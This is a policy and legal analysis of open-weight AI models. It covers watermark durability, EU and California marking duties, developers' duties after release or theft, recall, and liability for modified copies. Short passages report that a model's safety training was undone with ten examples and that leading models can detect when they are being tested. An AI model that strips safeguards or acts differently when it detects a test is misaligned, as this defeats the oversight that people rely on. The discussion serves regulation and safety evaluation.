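Merging a marked model with other models can also remove its watermark. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) introduces the first watermark designed specifically to survive merging, and tests it on repeated merges with several fine-tuned models. The hardest test was a merge with the unmarked original. A developer can make that merge harder by never publishing an unmarked version, but it is too late to do this for models already released without a watermark.

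More marked training text also helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on about nine billion tokens with KGW-altered probabilities. The usual method adds the mark after training, with 40 million tokens. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, they detected the watermark in 91% of the first model's texts, compared with 48% for the usual method. After the same number of steps on web text, the figures were 57% and 47%. Nobody knows whether this result holds for leading models, and finding out would be expensive.

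### A watermark for images

Image models have the same weakness. The original software for Stable Diffusion added an invisible watermark as a separate step, which users could skip by deleting a line of code. Stable Signature, a method that researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria published in 2023, instead builds the watermark into the decoder, the part of the model that turns an internal representation into pixels. The researchers fine-tuned the decoder so that every image it produces carries the same 48-bit number, which a separate program can read even after some cropping or compression. If each bit the program read from an unmarked image were a coin toss, about one unmarked image in three million would match at least 41 of the 48 bits.

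Anyone with a copy can fine-tune the decoder again or replace it with a compatible unmarked one. Stable Diffusion's original unmarked decoder is already public.

### The marking duty in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. A provider is roughly whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

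The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but providers who sign generally have to mark content with both digitally signed metadata (information stored alongside the content in the file) and a watermark that people can't notice. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), free-form text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens needs neither. The 200-token threshold makes statistical sense because a short text gives a detector little evidence.

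Signatories must also offer a detection tool, usually free, and make their watermark detectors work with other providers' by 2 February 2027. Otherwise, someone checking a suspicious picture would have to try every company's detector.

The duty applies to systems, meaning a model together with the software that lets people use it, and not to models alone. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that an early draft of the Code would have imposed firm commitments on model developers that signed it, but the final version only encourages them to put marks in their models. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, companies that build systems on other people's models can rely on such marks but remain responsible for complying.

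The Commission's guidelines take a similar approach to open-weight models. Reed Smith reports that open-source AI systems remain subject to Article 50, and that the guidelines distinguish them from open-source components such as models. The guidelines also say that unforeseeable or unauthorised use of a system in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider under Article 50. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, states that the guidelines apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, but the duty in the Act could take effect before then.

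So Article 50(2) probably doesn't require the developer in the running example to mark output if it published only weights, but it does if the developer also runs a chatbot for people in the EU. If A sells a medical writing service there, A is the provider and must mark the text, whether or not the developer marked the model. This is fairly easy for A because it controls the software that picks the tokens. It can add a sampling watermark with its own key and doesn't need a mark that survives fine-tuning.

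User B uploaded only weights, so B probably supplied a component rather than a system. If B also ran a public demonstration, the duty could apply to B. A signatory's terms must forbid people from removing its marks, but B has already broken other terms and may break this one too.

Hospital C may be a provider without realising it. If its technicians build their own tool around B's file and put it into use under the hospital's name, C may have to mark the tool's output itself, unless an exception applies, such as the one for tools that only help with standard editing. If C buys a finished product, the seller has to do the marking. As a deployer, C has a separate duty under Article 50(4) to label deepfakes and AI-written text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. A public leaflet about vaccines could need a label, unless someone reviews it and takes editorial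 responsibility, but a letter to one patient would not.

When somebody strips the marks from a deepfake, it is unclear whether the platform that carries it or the provider whose marking failed should be liable. Slaughter and May find that the Code does not settle this question. A provider whose watermark met the Code's standard at least has a reasonable defence.

### The California AI Transparency Act

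California's law covers images, video and audio, but not text. A "covered provider" must include a hidden disclosure in content its system creates or substantially alters, giving the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. It must also offer a free tool for checking content, or direct users to someone else's. The law originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed that threshold on 30 September 2026. The law now covers anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California, with a few exemptions.

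SB 1000 also replaced a rule in the California Legislature's 2024 text that required a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled the disclosures. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected in June 2026 that revocation conflicts with open-source licences, which are designed to be perpetual and irrevocable.

The current text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, works like this:

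1. A provider that licenses its system must tell the licensee about the duties in the Act.
2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice must repair the system or stop using and supplying it, including any copies and modified versions. It has 96 hours to report to the provider which it did.
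4. If no report arrives, or the licensee reports that it did neither, the provider must inform California's Attorney General.

The provider has no duty to monitor or investigate licensees. A developer that used an irrevocable licence can now comply, because it can send a notice instead of ending the authorisation. The licensee's duty to stop also comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone owns copyright in the weights. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and for covered providers each day counts as a new violation.

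According to the law firm O'Melveny, a 2025 amendment bars hubs, meaning websites that offer a generative system's code or weights for download, from knowingly making available a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. The rule applies from 1 January 2027. SB 1000 kept it but greatly widened its effect, because the disclosure duty no longer depends on the number of users.

A weights file alone probably couldn't comply. A mark trained into the weights, like Stable Signature's, is the same in every image, so it can't record when someone made the image or give it a unique identifier. Software around the model can add those details, but whoever holds a copy can run the model without that software. The Act requires disclosures that are permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as technically feasible. A court might read that limit as excusing open-weight developers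 from most of the duty, or as requiring the best mark they can manage. A cautious hub might act before a court decides, by asking uploaders to declare that their models comply or by removing image models it has doubts about.

Suppose the developer's model also draws medical illustrations and people in California can download it. The developer is then a covered provider, and A is probably both its licensee and a covered provider, since A made and published a new version. If A's fine-tuning broke the disclosures and the developer finds out, the developer must act within 72 hours and A must respond to any notice. B's version is public too, so the same duties probably apply to B. But the developer has to notify only licensees it can identify, and a username may not be enough to identify someone.

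The developer could instead write to the hub. The hub's duty depends on what it knows, and a letter with test results showing that the model B uploaded places no disclosures would make it hard for the hub to claim ignorance after 1 January. C is probably not a covered provider, because it uses its copy internally. C also received the model without a licence, so it is doubtful that C is a licensee who has to respond to a notice.

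### What a missing watermark shows

Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a text came from the developer's watermarked model or from somewhere else, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of other texts. If the detector finds 98% of the model's texts, a negative result reduces the probability that the model wrote this one from 50% to about 2%. If the suspected source is instead a fine-tuned copy, and the detector finds only 17% of its texts, a negative result reduces the probability only to about 46%.

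A missing mark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text or that the model behind it is original. It also doesn't show that anyone deliberately removed a mark, since A's fine-tuning or C's choice of software could also leave the text unmarked. It may not indicate a breach of the law either, because the text could be too short or come from a system the rules don't cover.

A positive result is much more informative. With the weaker detector, it would raise the probability from 50% to about 94%. But every downloaded copy of the model has the same mark, so a positive result doesn't show which downloader produced the text. As with secret prompts, a developer that supplies weights to only a few licensees could give each copy its own key. Zhao and colleagues found that text marked with one key triggered the detectors for other keys about as often as unmarked text did.

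A regulator can learn much more by taking samples directly from a service. If A claims to use a watermark that its detector finds in 96% of long texts, the regulator can request five separate long texts from A's product and test them unedited. If A does watermark its output, the chance that all five test negative is about one in ten million, so five negative results would be strong evidence that it doesn't. The regulator can't run the same test on C's internal system unless C agrees to give access or the law compels it to.

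## What the original developer still owes after release or theft

Suppose the developer in the running example learns, a year after release, that its model often gets children's drug doses wrong. It can't reach the copies that Company A, user B and Hospital C hold, but it still has the original file, its training records, its own website and staff who know the model well. A law can reasonably require the developer to use these, but not to do anything that would need access to other people's computers.

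| Task | What the developer can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Retest the original and any derivatives on hubs | Test copies that people run privately |
| Monitoring | Watch its own service, hubs and public forums | See what people ask every copy |
| Warning | Publish a notice and write to known users | Be sure that every holder reads it |
| Fixing | Publish a corrected version | Make holders install it |
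| Distribution | Take down its own page and close its own service | Delete files on other people's machines |
| Security | Protect unreleased versions and its own copies | Get a stolen file back |
| Reporting | Tell regulators about thefts and harms it knows of | Report harms that nobody has traced to the model |

A warning would probably help C most, but C runs B's renamed upload, so C's technicians wouldn't recognize the model from a notice that gives only the developer's name for it. If the developer has matched B's upload to its own model, it can add B's file name and the file's checksum to the notice.

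A detailed warning also helps people who want to exploit the fault. The operator of a hosted model can fix a fault first and describe it afterwards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model has to describe the fault while faulty copies are still running, and some faulty copies will always be running. The developer could publish a general warning and send the details only to known users such as A, but C would then find it harder to check its own copy.

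A corrected version has a similar limit. A would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights and retest the result, so it may delay switching unless the warning is alarming.

### What the EU requires of every provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can do a wide range of different tasks. The provider is usually the original developer, though a company that changes a model enough can become one too. A developer outside the EU has the same duties if it places its model on the EU market, according to the European Commission. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four main duties:

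1. Keep technical documentation of how the developer trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to regulators on request.
2. Give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

The developer can do all of this without controlling any copy of the model. It must also keep both sets of documentation up to date, so if it learns about the dosing fault after release, it should document the fault.

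Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. A company like A can inspect an exempt model's weights but can't tell from them which safety tests the developer ran or what went wrong in those tests.

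A restrictive licence may not qualify. The developer in the example forbids medical advice, so its licence allows only some uses. Meta's Llama 4 licence seems even less likely to qualify, because it withholds rights to the multimodal models from people in the EU. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released under Apache 2.0, should qualify easily unless it has systemic risk.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

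A model loses the open-source exemption if it has "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance for these models assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

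Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. These duties are the same for open and closed models, although the developer of an open model has fewer ways to reduce a risk after release.

A voluntary Code of Practice, separate from the one on marking AI-generated content, describes how to comply. Providers who don't follow it must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. Under the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, signatories choose safeguards that suit their planned release of the model and can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. A developer planning an open release therefore can't rely on a filter that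 exists only on its own servers. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data and delaying publication of the weights.

### Monitoring copies that the developer cannot see

The Code requires signatories to monitor a model after they put it on the market, but not to observe every use. If they run their own service with the model, they must monitor the model there. For everything else, the Code gives examples of methods, several of which work without any access to the copies:

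- collecting feedback from users and offering anonymous reporting channels;
- paying people who find faults;
- searching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use the model;
- gathering information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow;
- supporting outside research on the model.

These methods will miss most private use. A search of public forums might find B's upload, but it won't reveal what doctors at C ask the model. A reporting form helps only if the person harmed knows which model was involved.

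Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. An open-weight developer can do some of this by publishing the weights, but it may still have to supply any unreleased version it trained without refusals, unless an exception for comparatively safe models applies.

In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) read the Code as a concession that open-weight models are hard to monitor. In their view, it encourages developers to focus instead on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and telling the companies that build on a model about its risks.

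It is less clear when monitoring can stop. Under the Code's glossary, it ends when the model is retired from the market. A developer could take down its own page and argue that the model has been retired, even though other people still offer copies. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist's mirror may not count. On that reading, the developer could stop monitoring after a takedown that barely changed the risk. The Code's commitment to report serious incidents covers the model's entire lifecycle, so a developer that stopped monitoring might still have to report incidents that others brought to its attention.

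### Securing the weights and reporting a theft

The Act's security duty is partly meant to prevent uncontrolled copies. *Recital 115*, which explains the duty's purpose, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft. Under the Code, signatories protect a model until they securely delete its weights or the weights are available for anyone to download.

A model is exempt from this commitment if at least one downloadable model is more capable, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing a weaker model than one they could download. As open models improve, a developer can drop the Code's protections for more of its older hosted models. The exemption seems sensible when the downloadable model is better at everything, but it is harder to apply when the hosted model is worse overall but better at, say, finding software flaws.

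Suppose the engineer in the earlier example steals a hosted model and sells it privately to the start-up. The developer must keep protecting its own copies, because the weights still aren't publicly available. This protection is worthwhile because the next thief could be more dangerous than a start-up. If the engineer later posts the file online, the commitment for that model seems to end, because the Code doesn't require the developer to be the one who publishes the weights. The developer would still have to protect any newer, more capable model on the same servers.

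The Code sets deadlines for a first report to regulators, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

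The developer must also report if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused the event. It then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The developer can therefore resolve an incident without recovering the stolen file.

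The Act itself may not require a developer to report a theft that has hurt nobody. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or serious damage, and doesn't mention theft. The Code adopts the Act's definitions but also sets a separate deadline for reporting the theft of weights. A signatory that didn't report such a theft would be relying on a technical argument that the Commission is unlikely to welcome.

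If a child at Hospital C receives the wrong dose and dies, the developer has ten days to report after it learns that its model was involved. It may never learn this, because B removed the developer's name from the model. The Code requires signatories to tell users, downstream companies and other third parties how to report incidents, but if the developer put those instructions in the model card, B deleted them too.

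### What withdrawal and recall could mean for downloaded weights

The Commission can evaluate a model itself, with help from independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 93* then lets it request that the provider restrict the model's supply, withdraw the model or recall it. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk in some other way, the Commission can make that offer binding and take no further action. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

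These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, did not change the recall power or the relevant definitions.

The definitions of withdrawal and recall, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* reproduces, come from ordinary product law. Withdrawal means trying to prevent a system "in the supply chain being made available on the market". Recall means trying to achieve the "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling ..." of a system. Both definitions refer to AI systems, while Article 93 concerns models, so the Commission would have to apply them by analogy.

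Each definition covers "any measure aiming to" achieve its goal. This wording suits downloaded weights, because a measure can qualify even if it fails to get every copy out of service. To withdraw the model in the running example, the developer could take down its page, stop offering the model through its own service, tell cloud companies that license it to do the same, and ask hubs to remove mirrors and derivatives. For a recall, it could write to A and everyone else on its download list, asking them to stop using the model, delete it and confirm that they have done so. It could also publish the names and checksums of known copies, so that C might recognise its own.

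It is still uncertain how much of this the Commission would demand. A developer that posted one short notice would have trouble showing that it was seriously aiming at a recall. Records of whom it contacted and how they responded would be much better evidence. The developer can end A's permission if A has broken a restrictive licence, but it can only ask A to stop using the model if it released it under Apache 2.0, which is irrevocable. A developer that had released only encrypted weights could disable many copies by refusing to renew their keys.

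Even in principle, a recall wouldn't cover everyone. It covers systems supplied to deployers, such as Hospital C, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as someone running the model at home for fun.

Recall makes even less sense after a theft. The Commission could request that the developer withdraw its hosted model, but this would cut off paying customers and leave the thief's copy running. A request to tighten security or help potential victims would be more useful. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU.

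The Code may also require signatories to act before the Commission does. If they find that a model's systemic risks are no longer acceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The Code gives licence changes as an example of a restriction, but a new licence mainly affects future downloads.

### Three state laws and a vetoed bill

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws for developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. If the developer of such a model has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. As under the EU's Code, the developer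 no longer has to protect the weights once it has released them openly.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service steals a developer's best model, the developer may therefore have nothing to report under this rule for months or years, even though a warning would be most useful before anyone gets hurt.

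New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 counted the theft or accidental release of weights as an incident if it showed an increased risk of serious harm. The governor signed the bill after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law.

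Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a developer's security matches its published description, which a framework or an incident report can't show.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed a US federal framework that would require developers to report any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights within 15 days, whether or not it had hurt anyone. This seems better than California's definition, since the developer is often the only one who knows about the theft. A report could help other developers look for the same intruder and let the government prepare for misuse, though it wouldn't recover the weights.

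An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to requiring a recall. It would have made developers build in a way to carry out a "full shutdown" before training a large model. Developers of open-weight models objected to early drafts because nobody can shut down a stranger's copy. In the final text, the duty covered training and any models or derivatives "controlled by a developer", so it didn't extend to copies on other people's machines. The bill would also have required developers to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if it increased the risk of serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

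### Whether irreversibility justifies compulsory testing

Developers cannot undo an open release, so legislators might require more of them beforehand. The question of whether they should do so became a public dispute in July 2026, after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the performance of leading American models at much lower cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation.

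On 24 July, a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining, but Anthropic did not.

The letter's signatories accept that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that this doesn't justify a ban. They say open weights increase competition and let hospitals, universities and small companies use advanced AI without depending on one supplier. They also say that defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. In their view, closed models carry risks too, because outsiders may not notice when the models fail and because concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure.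 The signatories want to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in a company post. He denied ever having supported a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He also thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be criminals. Instead, he wanted mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological attacks, and whether the model has dangerous aims or behaviour of its own.

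Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly about whether wide access favours defenders. He thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. He wants such questions to be tested case by case.

The case for testing first is that a developer can still publish a harmless model after holding it back for a few months, but can't take back a dangerous one after release. The letter's standard of "demonstrated harms" works much better for a hosted model, which its operator can change after the first incident. With open weights, the harm that proves the danger may come from a copy that nobody can stop. A year earlier, Özcan and colleagues similarly warned that a developer might learn only after release that its model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

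But delaying a release also has drawbacks. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a break-in at the company after hosted models refused to help, and a long testing queue would have postponed that kind of benefit. Holding back one model also achieves little if people can already download another that is just as dangerous. This is a good reason to compare a new model with those already available, but the comparison gives developers an incentive to justify each release by pointing to the last one.

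Test results can also mislead. Tse and colleagues note that leading models can increasingly detect tests, and that ordinary tests give only a lower limit on what a modified model could do. A useful test of an open-weight model would therefore include serious attempts to remove its safeguards and train it for harmful tasks. A law that required the same tests for open and closed models might leave out these attempts.

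Some developers would also fall outside testing laws. An American law wouldn't bind a developer that trains and publishes a model in China, so Amodei says testing would have to be global. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they threaten it too. Anthropic's June proposal covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, but only if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A smaller company could publish an equally capable model without being covered, and nobody could retrieve that model either. In extreme cases, the proposal also lets an agency seek restrictions on models already in use, which would work far better on hosted models than on downloaded ones.

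Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect that business. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Hugging Face hosts the files. The letter also supports rigorous evaluation, so the two positions are closer than the quarrel suggested. But it doesn't discuss whether the law should require evaluation before release, which is Amodei's main demand.

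### Releasing in stages

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework offers a way to decide how openly to release a particular model. It divides models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the model's safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer can give access to vetted researchers, approve individual downloads, or offer the model through its own servers while it decides about the weights.
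- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

To choose a zone, developers consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could withstand the resulting harm. As society's defenses improve, a model that is too dangerous to publish this year could become acceptable in three years, for example if companies that make synthetic DNA had started screening every order. The framework gives no formula for combining the four factors, so two developers could choose different zones for the same model. It also leaves the decision with the developer, which Amodei's proposal would change.

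Under the framework, a model that exceeds the best closed models should have the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. Developers should test again after a significant change, such as new training methods or the ability to use tools. They should also assess the combined effect of successive releases, because small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each looked acceptable on its own.

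Releasing GLM-5.3 in stages could not stop someone from altering it for offensive hacking once Z.AI had published the weights. Under the framework, developers should prepare for that risk by attacking their own models before release and judging them by the most dangerous version a skilled team could make.

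## Duties and liability of those who modify, supply or use a copy

Hospital C doesn't know who developed its model, so it can't ask the developer for help when the model gets a child's dose wrong. It still owes the child proper care. If the parents sue, the court will mainly look at what the hospital did with the model, regardless of whether it bought the file, downloaded it or received a stolen copy. Laws on fraud, discrimination and data protection also apply to a company that uses a copied model, much as they would if its staff did the same work by hand.

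Unlike licences and trade secret claims, rules about conduct can be enforced even if nobody owns the weights or the developer is unwilling to sue. But someone still has to identify the person or organisation responsible.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act sets no threshold for how much a company must change a general-purpose model before taking on a provider's duties. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) considers a modifier to be the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

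Company A can check this with a common estimate:

training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Suppose the original model has 30 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold is 9 × 10^23. If A fine-tunes the whole model on 200 million tokens of medical text, it uses 3.6 × 10^19 operations, which is 1/25,000 of the threshold. A would have to train on five trillion tokens to reach it.

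If A cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. Here that would be about 3.3 × 10^22, or 1/27 of the threshold A calculated. A would still be far below it, but a company that retrained a model much more heavily could become a provider only because it didn't know the model's history.

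A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier takes on the extra safety duties. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

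Gomes objects that the threshold misses the most dangerous modifications, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power. In one experiment Gomes cites, researchers undid the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The Commission could reply that the one-third figure is only an indication, and that stripping the safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. But the Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the risks of such large modifications, which suggests that the provider should foresee the risks of smaller ones. The original developer would then have to plan for cheap attacks before release, and the person who carried one out would have no obligations as a model provider.

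User B probably owes nothing as a model provider either, since B renamed a file but did not develop or train anything.

A company can also become a provider without modifying a model. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution and use, and another company builds the model into a system that it sells in the EU, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. Meta's licence for Llama 4's multimodal models may have this effect. Another company would then presumably have to document training that only Meta could describe.

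### What Hospital C owes as a deployer

Most of the AI Act's duties for deployers concern high-risk systems. Suppose C uses its model to rank emergency patients by urgency, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The rules for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices, to 2 August 2028. A commercial tool that recommends drug doses would probably fall under the later date.

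The table shows the main duties for the emergency system and whether C could meet them if it bought the system from a seller that has since disappeared.

| Duty | Can C meet it alone? |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Only if the seller supplied adequate ones |
| Have trained staff oversee the system, with authority to overrule it | Yes |
| Check that the data it enters are relevant and representative | Yes |
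| Monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk | Yes, but C may not hear of faults found elsewhere |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Yes, if the system produces them |
| Tell patients that the system helps make decisions about them | Yes |
| Assess the effect on people's rights before first use, if C provides a public service | Mostly |
| Report serious incidents to the seller and the authorities | To the authorities, yes |

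The Act has a rule for the problem in the last row. If a deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer takes on the provider's duty to report serious incidents to the authorities.

C has many more duties if its technicians built the system themselves around B's file, because C is then the system's provider as well as its deployer. It must manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, write technical documentation and, before using the system, assess whether it complies with the Act. C would also become the provider if it bought a general writing assistant and used it to rank emergency patients, a purpose the seller never intended.

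C can do some of this work alone, such as testing the model on its own past cases, which may show more about how well the model ranks C's patients than the developer's tests would. But C cannot reconstruct how the developer trained the model. The Act requires companies that supply models for high-risk systems to share the necessary information under a written agreement, and it doesn't exempt open-weight general-purpose models. C has no such agreement and doesn't know whom to ask for one, so it would do better to move to a documented model before December 2027.

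### Who pays for an injury in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they took reasonable care. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Lawyers disagreed about whether the 1985 directive it replaces covered software. The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If C started using its tool before then, the 1985 directive still applies to the tool.

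Under the new directive, an individual can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This should help claimants who can't explain what went wrong inside a model, such as the parents of an injured child.

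The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a model for free would usually qualify. The developer in the example probably wouldn't, because its licence forbids certain uses and the directive's preamble describes open-source software as something people can freely use, modify and redistribute. A company that publishes a model under Apache 2.0 to attract customers to its paid service is a less clear case. A manufacturer that puts a hobbyist's model into a commercial product isn't exempt, and is liable for any defect the model causes in the product.

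The preamble excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, so a developer that published only weights could also argue that a weights file is only information until someone runs it. A claimant would answer that the weights determine how the finished product behaves, so they are a component of it. The claimant's argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet decided the question.

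How long a manufacturer stays liable depends on its control over the product. It is normally liable for defects that existed when it released the product. If it keeps control afterwards, it is also liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates. The operator of a hosted model clearly has that ability, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as control.

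Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, is liable as a manufacturer. Whether a modification is substantial depends on how it affects the product's performance, purpose and risks, not on how much computing power it took. Company A could therefore be liable for its medical model even though it used only 1/25,000 of the computing power that would make it a model provider. It can escape liability for defects in parts of the product that its modification did not affect. To show that the dosing fault was already in the original model, A would have to test both versions, so it should keep a copy of the original.

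A hospital that buys a finished product and uses it is not the manufacturer under the directive, so Gomes's statement that deployers of modified models bear product liability is too broad. But the directive treats someone who makes a product for their own use as a manufacturer, which would include C if its technicians built the tool. The older rules had a similar effect in *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish case about a kidney that became unusable after staff flushed it with a defective fluid made in a hospital pharmacy. The Court of Justice held that the hospital's owner could not avoid liability by arguing that it had made the fluid for its own medical service or that taxpayers funded the treatment.

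### Whether somebody else's misuse ends responsibility

In an American negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it and caused the harm. A court would compare C's conduct with that of a careful hospital, including whether C had tested the model on children's doses and whether a doctor checked each recommendation. Without either safeguard, C would have trouble defending its use of a dosing tool from an anonymous account. It might also have to bear the full cost itself, since companies running open-weight models themselves may lack the indemnity that hosted services often provide, as Cooley notes.

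Liability is harder to determine when someone supplied a model that a third party then used to hurt people. A third party's deliberate crime often breaks the legal connection between a careless act and an injury, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the act careless.

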